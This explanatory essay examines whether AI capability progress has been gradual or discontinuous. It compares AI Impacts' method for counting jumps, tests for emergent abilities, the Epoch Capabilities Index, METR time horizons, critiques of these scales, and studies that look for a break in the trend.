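# Discontinuous or gradual progress in AI capabilities, and whether combined improvements create new kinds of capability

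## What would count as a jump, and what as a new kind of capability?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is discontinuous when a new system performs far better than expected from the earlier trend, and gradual when each system improves on the last by roughly the expected amount. Researchers disagree about which description fits recent AI, partly because the leading systems have improved in several ways at once. They solve harder problems, handle images, sound and video as well as text, and follow instructions better. Some researchers think these gains together have produced new kinds of ability, while others think the gains continue existing trends.

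*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, performance improves across many tasks together, and people have longer to notice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accepts that particular abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. That position is consistent because the dispute combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others.

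### Three claims on one set of scores

Imagine a test marked out of 100, on which the best available system scored 20, 30, 40 and 50 in four successive years. The next three years might go like this.

| Year | Old trend continues | Level jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| 6 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| 7 | 80 | 100 | 95 |

A level jump is a result well ahead of what the earlier trend predicted. Here the fifth-year score is twenty points above the old line, which makes it two years early, and afterwards progress returns to ten points a year. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. No single result in the last column stands out, and the score of 65 is only half a year early, but the systems now gain fifteen points a year and are a year and a half ahead by year seven. Both can happen at once, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports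 for the models trained to reason at length.

The table has no column for the third claim, that a new capability category has appeared, because the total score cannot show it. Suppose that in the sixth year systems begin to solve a type of problem on which every earlier system scored zero, while their other gains slow slightly. The total could still be 70, exactly on the old trend. A system could also reach 80 just by making fewer mistakes on familiar questions, which would be a large level jump without a new kind of capability.

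Very fast progress can still be smooth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches human level soon. Even if AI does reach human level early, it could still progress from there to far more capable systems without a jump.

### How developers build and test these systems

Most of the argument concerns large language models and the systems built on them. These models are neural networks, mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During pretraining, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, and often images and audio, while an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the data better. For text, that means predicting the next word or piece of a word. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model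 predicts text that the developers held back, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, and researchers call the formulas that describe this fall scaling laws. According to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, scores on individual tasks change less smoothly than next-word prediction does.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Developers train reasoning models, largely by RL, to work through a problem at length before answering, which takes extra computing power every time someone uses the model. A multimodal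 model handles images, sound or video as well as text. Alignment training is meant to make a model do what people intend and avoid harm, two aims that conflict when a user intends harm.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Bengio and colleagues list several reasons to be cautious about the scores. The questions may have been in a model's training data, which inflates its score, and systems often do better in controlled tests than in messy real-world work. In one of their examples, an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

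### Counting jumps in years

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts went looking for level jumps in the history of technology, as a guide to what AI might do. The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they updated until 2020, is to extrapolate the past trend and then ask how many years the old rate would have needed to produce the new result. In symbols:

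jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last value

In their own illustration, a technology was at 600 units five years ago, was improving by two units a year, and is now suddenly at 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. (The same calculation for the invented test gives 30 ÷ 10 − 1, or two years.) Subtracting the elapsed time excludes cases where a technology only catches up with its trend. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the method records no jump.

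Estimating the "old rate" takes a good deal of judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* required at least two earlier data points, usually assumed that a trend was linear or exponential, and called a jump robust only if it clearly departed from a well-formed trend. The choice of curve can greatly change the result. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and on the usual assumptions it was some 400 years early. But the growth of warships had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the ship was only 11 or 13 years early against such a curve.

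AI Impacts studied 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump of at least ten years, and fifteen contained one of at least a century. Twelve of those fifteen had a jump of at least a century that was also robust. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are better treated as upper limits for technology in general than as estimates.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had slowly risen from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them about seven thousand years ahead of the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the time it took to send a short message, because the alternative was a ship that needed more than a week. The cable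 was so slow, though, that a ship would still have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

Land speed records show a slope change with hardly any jump. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164, but no single record came ten years earlier than steady progress across all the records would have predicted. Slope changes more often came with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp slope change at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

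Almost none of the jumps were in AI. The ratings of the best chess programs show no jump of ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Nor was there one in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main competition and set off much of the present AI boom. Grace puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Progress may have been abrupt even without a ten-year jump, because ten years is a harsh standard in a field that moves in months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that the best systems get close to full marks on most AI benchmarks within years or even months of their introduction. On such a test, a ten-year jump may be arithmetically impossible. In the invented series, a perfect score in year five would be a jump of only four years. Where the scale has no top, a ten-year jump can be absurdly large. Bengio and colleagues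 report that the length of software task which AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, a ten-year jump would take agents from half-hour tasks to tasks of about 70,000 hours, roughly a person's whole career. A one-year jump would more than triple task length, but AI Impacts' method would exclude it.

### Four tests for a new category

Measuring a result in years of progress shows how far ahead it is, but not whether it demonstrates a new kind of ability. People who claim that an ability is of a new kind tend to have one of four tests in mind, often without saying which.

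By the simplest definition, an ability is new if systems go from almost never managing a task to managing it reliably. Adding three-digit numbers is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Researchers have called such abilities emergent since 2022, and they still disagree about how much of the suddenness comes from the way the tasks are scored.

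Mertens and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor list and had 41 language models attempt examples of them. People with experience of the job then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

log-odds of an acceptable answer = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(time the task takes a person)

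Waves and tides differ in *b*, the steepness of the curve relating success rate to task length. The estimated value is −0.27, which means that if models succeed on 60% of tasks of some length, they succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. If the curve were ten times as steep, they would succeed on about 9% of the longer tasks, and each improvement in the models would turn failure into success on a narrow band of tasks. Newer models instead raised the whole curve by about the same amount. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70%.

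This is good evidence that models did not leap from never succeeding to succeeding reliably at most text-based office work. But the sample is biased toward that result. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks for which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least a tenth. That filter probably removed much of the work that models always failed at, which is where such a leap would have to start. They also point out that earlier studies of software and research tasks found a much steeper curve.

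A second test is whether an improvement, whatever its size, crossed a practical threshold, so that people now use the system differently. CSET remarks that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. The nine-point scale in Mertens and colleagues' survey has such a threshold between six, where someone has to revise the answer, and seven, where it can be used as it stands. But use depends on much besides ability. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. Judged by use, the new category would therefore appear years after the ability did, and a price cut could seem to create one even if ability had not changed.

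Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which success at a task comes with new internal representations, compact summaries that replace a mass of detail. They compare this to fluid dynamics, which describes a liquid by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. On this test, it doesn't matter how abruptly a capability appears. For addition, the test is whether the network has stored a great many sums or formed a general procedure for carrying digits, and its score on familiar sums might be the same either way. This test seems closest to what "different in kind" ought to mean, but it is also the hardest to apply, because it requires working out what the network is doing. Krakauer and colleagues think that language models show emergent capabilities at best, and they regard emergent intelligence, the use of a few compact ideas across a broad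 range of problems, as unproven.

The remaining test is whether anyone could have predicted the ability from its parts. In *Emergence*, a survey that runs from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and the parts lack. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single water molecule. This definition alone is too broad for AI. No individual weight in a neural network can add or translate, so every ability of the network would qualify. A stricter test requires that someone who knew how well a system performed the component skills could not have forecast the combined one. McKenzie treats this unpredictability as separate from novelty, and finds that nobody has established whether either requires the other. Unpredictability also depends on the forecaster. An ability that surprises everyone this year may look predictable next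 year, once someone has thought of the right components to measure.

The tests can give opposite answers about the same event, such as the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in some 16 hours, at around four times the liners' record speed. AI Impacts counts the flight as a 351-year jump in how fast a military payload could make the crossing. The flight also clearly passed a practical threshold, because an aeroplane that cannot fly the roughly 1,600 miles from shore to shore is useless for the purpose, however fast it goes. The case is weaker on success rates, because a single crossing does not show that aeroplanes could make the trip reliably. The mechanism was new only in comparison with ships, since Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber.

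The flight fails the test of being unpredictable, because someone who plotted the range of aircraft, and not only the record for crossing the Atlantic, could have seen the jump coming. Grace explains that aircraft had been gaining speed and range gradually since 1903, and that years of gains in speed reached the transatlantic record all at once when the range became sufficient. Had the Wright brothers' first aeroplane been able to cross the ocean at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

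## How is AI progress measured, and can any measure size a jump?

AI Impacts expresses a jump in years by subtracting one score from another and dividing by the previous yearly gain. This makes sense only on an interval scale, where a point is worth the same everywhere. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, because going from 10 to 11 degrees is as much warming as going from 30 to 31. An ordinal scale, like the finishing places in a race, gives only the order. Researchers mostly track AI progress with benchmark scores, capability indices, time horizons or pretraining loss, and it is doubtful whether any of these is an interval scale of capability.

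### Raw scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A raw benchmark score, usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, measures ability poorly near the ends of its range. Guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and mistakes in the questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A single benchmark also covers a limited range of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor, GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

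The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes, combines dozens of benchmarks to cover a wider range. Anson Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability, give each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relate them by

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

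Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score σ(2 × (1.60 − 2)), or 31%, and GPT-5 σ(2 × (2.65 − 2)), or 79%.

The researchers worked backwards from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using an algorithm to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps make it possible to compare them all, much as shared opponents let a rating system compare two chess players who have never met. The scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so both are conventions. Epoch AI currently sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

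### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI in units of human time. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that runs of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable times, and METR relied on an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, using the formula that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*:

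probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, and *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 should pass 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This slope is realistic, since Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

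Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

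Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't require test questions or data on how long tasks take people. At each point in a text that developers held back from training, the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability). A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69.

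### Lewis's case against all four

Gregory Lewis's August 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the fullest case against reading these measures as interval scales. Lewis argues that a test score has to reflect some skill, such as answering maths questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at maths. Either connection can be uneven, so equal gaps in score may not be equal gaps in capability. Loose connections are enough to rank models, because a model that scores higher is probably better, but measuring the size of a difference requires connections that are almost exact. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would call them 50% better.

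Loss has a real unit, but Lewis, who compares it to human reaction time, thinks it measures the wrong thing. Someone who responds in half the time is twice as fast but not twice as intelligent, even though reaction time is weakly related to intelligence.

The ECI's assumed curve determines the spacing between its scores. On the invented benchmark, going from 31% to 79% is worth 1.05 units of capability, and going from 79% to 95% is worth another 0.82, because the S-shaped (logistic) curve flattens near the top. With a straight line that stopped at 0% and 100%, the first improvement would be worth three times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried this alternative on their real data and found that it fitted about equally well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. Lewis thinks the choice matters little for the overall picture, since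 replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives nearly the same chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. But the choice of curve could easily change which of two neighbouring releases looks like the bigger step.

A more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to separate current models from each other and from the ones they expect soon. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark concentrated its questions in a narrower band of difficulty, small gains in ability would produce large gains in score, and progress could seem as fast as ever. The ECI's slopes are meant to correct for this, but the correction works only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis sees no reason why they all should.

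Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the reasoning models of the time were good at. METR's suite might have a similar fault, because it joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from one set to the other. Both measures show a speed-up in 2024, and these faults might explain part of it.

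Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive. Benchmarks could have become sharper while the index still measured ability correctly. Ho and colleagues checked for a related distortion, caused by developers training for particular tests. Models seemed only 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks where developers publish their results than on benchmarks that developers ignore, and a random split of the benchmarks could easily have produced a gap that size. This is somewhat reassuring about training for particular tests, but it is less relevant to Lewis's worry, because a benchmark that no developer had trained for could still favour reasoning models.

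Release timing can also distort measures of progress. If a company releases a much better model all at once, a chart of ranks rises by one place, but if it releases a hundred small upgrades along the way, the same chart shows a burst of progress. Epoch AI filled in values for every day between record-setting releases so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Its main conclusions were the same with and without this step. This answers the objection about timing fairly well, but it does not show that each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress.

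### The same four models on three axes

The ECI usually appears as a fairly straight line and the time horizon as an exponential curve, which makes it look as if they disagree about how fast AI is improving. In fact they nearly match. Ho and colleagues could predict horizons quite well from their capability scores (*R*² = 0.85), with

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

If *C* rises by the same amount every year, the horizon in this formula grows by the same factor every year. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually. According to Epoch AI, when the index was launched, about five points on its current scale corresponded to one doubling of the horizon.

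Epoch AI has also published both measures for many of the same models. The table shows four OpenAI models, with time horizons from METR's original, smaller task suite.

| Model | Released | Score on METR's tasks | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 37% | 127.3 | 6.6 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 49% | 135.2 | 22 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 56% | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
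| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 70% | 150.0 | 137 minutes |

Progress looks steady on the ECI, where each model adds seven or eight points, but it appears to accelerate sharply when measured by the horizon, which grows by 16 minutes, then 17, then 98.

Because of this difference, AI Impacts' formula gives opposite findings on different scales. Suppose the old trend is the rate of progress from GPT-4 Turbo to o1. On the ECI, GPT-5's gain over o1 equaled about four months of progress at that rate but took nearly eight, so GPT-5 was more than three months late. In minutes of time horizon, the gain equaled just over two years of progress, so GPT-5 was about 17 months early. On the logarithm of the horizon, it was about two months late. Three models are too few to establish a trend, the ECI and horizon figures come from different reasoning settings for o1 and GPT-5, and METR's range for GPT-5 ran from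 67 to 271 minutes. Better data would still not settle which scale to use.

Lewis thinks measuring capability in plain minutes gives absurd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. (At an 80% success rate, the update is only about 40% as large as everything before it.) Any exponential trend behaves this way. If the horizon doubles every six months, the last seven months always add more minutes than all of earlier history.

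Lewis suggests that the exponential may arise because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. An adult instantly recalls a multiplication table that a child has to work out, but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a doctoral exam. METR's own engineers were also about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. If time and difficulty are related in this way, a steady improvement in a model's ability would appear as an exponential rise in its horizon. Lewis concedes that time could instead be the natural unit, since employers pay for labour by the hour, and that test scores could be compressing it.

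The size of a jump depends on the measure, even for the best-known models. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimated that the later step was over one and a half times as large as the earlier one, though they warn that their data on the older models are sparse. Lewis calculated that it was about 30 times as large on METR's horizon. Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have underwhelmed people because so many models came out between it and GPT-4. Lewis's explanation is that the index doesn't measure impressiveness.

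### Replies, and a test on METR's data

Epoch AI treats its index as an interval scale. It says a ten-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a change in the trend's slope means progress has sped up or slowed down. It also says that other things people care about, including time horizons, need not rise in proportion to the index. Even with that caveat, Lewis objects to treating the scale as equally spaced, because the spacing comes from the assumed curve.

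A change in the pace of progress can also be hard to detect, even on a sound scale. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress with and without a sudden acceleration. Their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate further.

One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" already agrees with it. Another replied that the two charts show the same progress in different units, which Lewis had also said. A third pointed out that scientists took years to settle on a temperature scale, and that a difference of one degree still matters far more to someone cooling a quantum computer than to an astronomer. On this view, a measure is good enough if it predicts something concrete. That seems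 right for many purposes, but nobody can check a prediction against the size of a jump without first agreeing on a scale.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by fitting a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems. Their curve better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. Over most of the range, each doubling added about the same difficulty, but between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks of different lengths were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the table, the step from GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview falls within this range, so it was probably a smaller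 gain than the step from o1 to GPT-5, even though both multiplied the horizon by about 3.5.

This confirms that equal steps on METR's chart are not always equal gains. But the chart may still be a good record of how able each model is at METR's tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian's method estimates an ability score for each AI from its results on all the tasks. When they rescaled those scores, the results nearly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis. Lewis would reply that passing METR's tasks is still different from being capable in general.

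### The top of METR's task suite

METR's figures are least certain for the newest models, because it has few tasks hard enough to test them. In January 2026 its task suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and none takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned beside the results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

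Small choices in the method can change a model's estimated horizon by hours. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When METR (2026) recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though this assumed better performance than the model had shown. This happens because failing a few easy tasks makes the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The human times are also rough, since about one timed attempt in five misses a task's true length by more than a factor of three. METR expects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than listed, which would inflate the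 horizons of the best models.

The published figures put Opus 4.6's horizon about 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's. On the private tasks alone, the gain would be about 0.6 of a doubling, provided that Opus 4.5's horizon stayed roughly the same, as most models' horizons did. The newsletter *Understanding AI* sensibly expressed confidence that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but uncertainty about how much better.

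### If only the order is reliable

If Lewis is right that these measures reliably show only which model is better, people could still say how long one developer took to match another. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, scored higher than o1-preview on both the ECI and the time horizon, four months after o1-preview's release. The error ranges overlap, so the order is a little uncertain. But stretching or squeezing either scale would not change the four months, because the comparison uses only dates and order. For the same reason, people could still say when a model first passed a given benchmark score, or first succeeded at a task that every earlier model had failed.

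Level jumps are harder to establish from the order of scores alone. To know how early a record-breaking model is, someone has to extend the old trend to scores that no earlier model had reached, and order gives no guide to how fast the trend would have risen there. Order also can't support a claim that one jump was twice the size of another. Nor can it support a claim that progress has accelerated, because stretching or squeezing the scale can turn any curve that keeps rising into a straight line.

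Lewis does not think every rescaling is equally reasonable. People can often tell a large gap from a small one without an exact scale. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that the United States differs more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. In the same way, a jump that was large on raw scores, on the ECI and on the logarithm of the time horizon would be hard to dismiss as a matter of units. The case would be stronger if the benchmarks were older than the model, so that nobody could have designed them around its strengths. GPT-5 falls well short of this test in the table, where it looks early only if the horizon is in plain minutes.

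Lewis prefers to replace questions about general capability with narrower ones where possible, such as whether AI is causing more cyberattacks. For a broad summary, Lewis considers economic data, such as what customers will pay for a better model, the least bad option. Money is a real unit, but measuring in real units doesn't settle how far a trend can be extrapolated. For example, one commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

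## When did one period of progress end and another begin?

People usually divide the recent history of AI by product, as with the generations of OpenAI's GPT models, or by method, as with the reasoning era that began with o1-preview in September 2024 and the era of agents that followed. Researchers can also plot a measure of capability against time and look for the date when the trend changed. The dates they find depend on the measure, and few match the start of a named period.

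### Periods named after products and methods

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison dates progress by experience with products. Willison puts the first turning point in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that usually got Willison's everyday coding problems right. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which could solve a problem by brute force if it had a goal and the right tools. The third came in September and October, when several models became good at 3D modelling and at making games that were fun to play.

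Each of these dates marks a practical threshold for one experienced user. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model work on software, was nine months old in November 2025, but Willison had to correct its work too often for it to save time. Steady improvement would eventually produce such a turning point, and a programmer with easier problems would have reached it sooner. The December holidays also affected the timing. Willison recalls that many people spent them trying the new tools and were ready to use the tools for real work by January.

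Labels based on method have unclear boundaries. Epoch AI admits that "reasoning model" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: companies gave models more computing power for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Some models had only some of these changes. A participant in the online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept up with o1 on software tasks without producing long chains of reasoning, and that people suspected reinforcement learning was the reason.

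### How to test for a break

On a chart of capability against release date, steady progress is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *b* is the yearly rate. A slope change bends the line:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

Here *T* is the date of the break and *c* is the change in the yearly rate. The two parts of this line always meet at *T*. To allow for a jump in level as well, a researcher has to add a constant to the line after *T*.

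A bent line never fits past data worse than a straight one, because setting *c* to zero gives the straight line back. Someone in the same online discussion objected that you could always use the extra parameter to hit the last data point exactly. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters. One common method is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = *n* ln(*S*) + *k* ln(*n*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of data points, *S* is the sum of the squared errors and *k* is the number of parameters. The curve with the lowest BIC is preferred. A bend adds two parameters, its date and its change of slope. With 13 data points, a bent line has a lower BIC than a straight one if it cuts the sum of the squared errors by more than about a third, which isn't very hard when the computer can put the bend wherever it reduces the errors most.

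A tougher test is to fit each curve to the early data and see how well it predicts the later data. A curve that only fits noise in the early data will usually predict badly.

### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI ran this tougher test in its April 2026 study, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each measure as functions of *t*, the number of years since the first data point.

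| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A level jump, a slope change or both |
| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one break if the BIC favours it | At most one change |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gentle acceleration |
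| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b* ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*) | Capability becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

For the ECI, the first round used only data up to June 2024. The researchers fitted all eight curves, measured how far each one missed the later results, added one more data point and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They then checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions of the data, changed which curve did best.

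Three of the four measures had sped up. Across those three, splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning worked best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. METR's own figures also suggest a speed-up. It first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, the horizons of more recent models doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. METR had suspected a speed-up from the start, but it had only six data points then.

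The study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up on a particular date. On each measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split. An exponential has no break, so if that curve is right, nobody can say when the old period ended. The split also sorts models by type, and companies kept releasing both types after September 2024. Epoch AI probably gave the split an advantage by choosing the dividing line in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had done well, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known.

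Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can reward models automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such checks. Lewis's worry also applies, because benchmarks written in 2024 may have been unusually good at distinguishing between that year's models. The evidence supports a real acceleration in mathematics and programming around the arrival of reasoning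 models, but it is much weaker for other kinds of work.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because nobody can design it around reasoning models. Developers rarely publish it, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a series going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that we should track progress in prediction, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data.

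*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight segments to the log-perplexity of 13 models and finds a break in February 2026. The models were all tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a typical new model gave to the correct next piece of code therefore grew by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. The fit excludes an even stronger internal model.

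The early slope is an average over a period of very uneven progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better than both, and steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The ratio of seven is so high partly because OpenAI's loss had barely fallen for years.

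Some critics doubt the measurements. A model predicts text in pieces called tokens, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into those pieces. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. If the new tokenizer cuts code into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the switch can't have caused a faster fall in 2026, though it may have made the years before the break look flatter.

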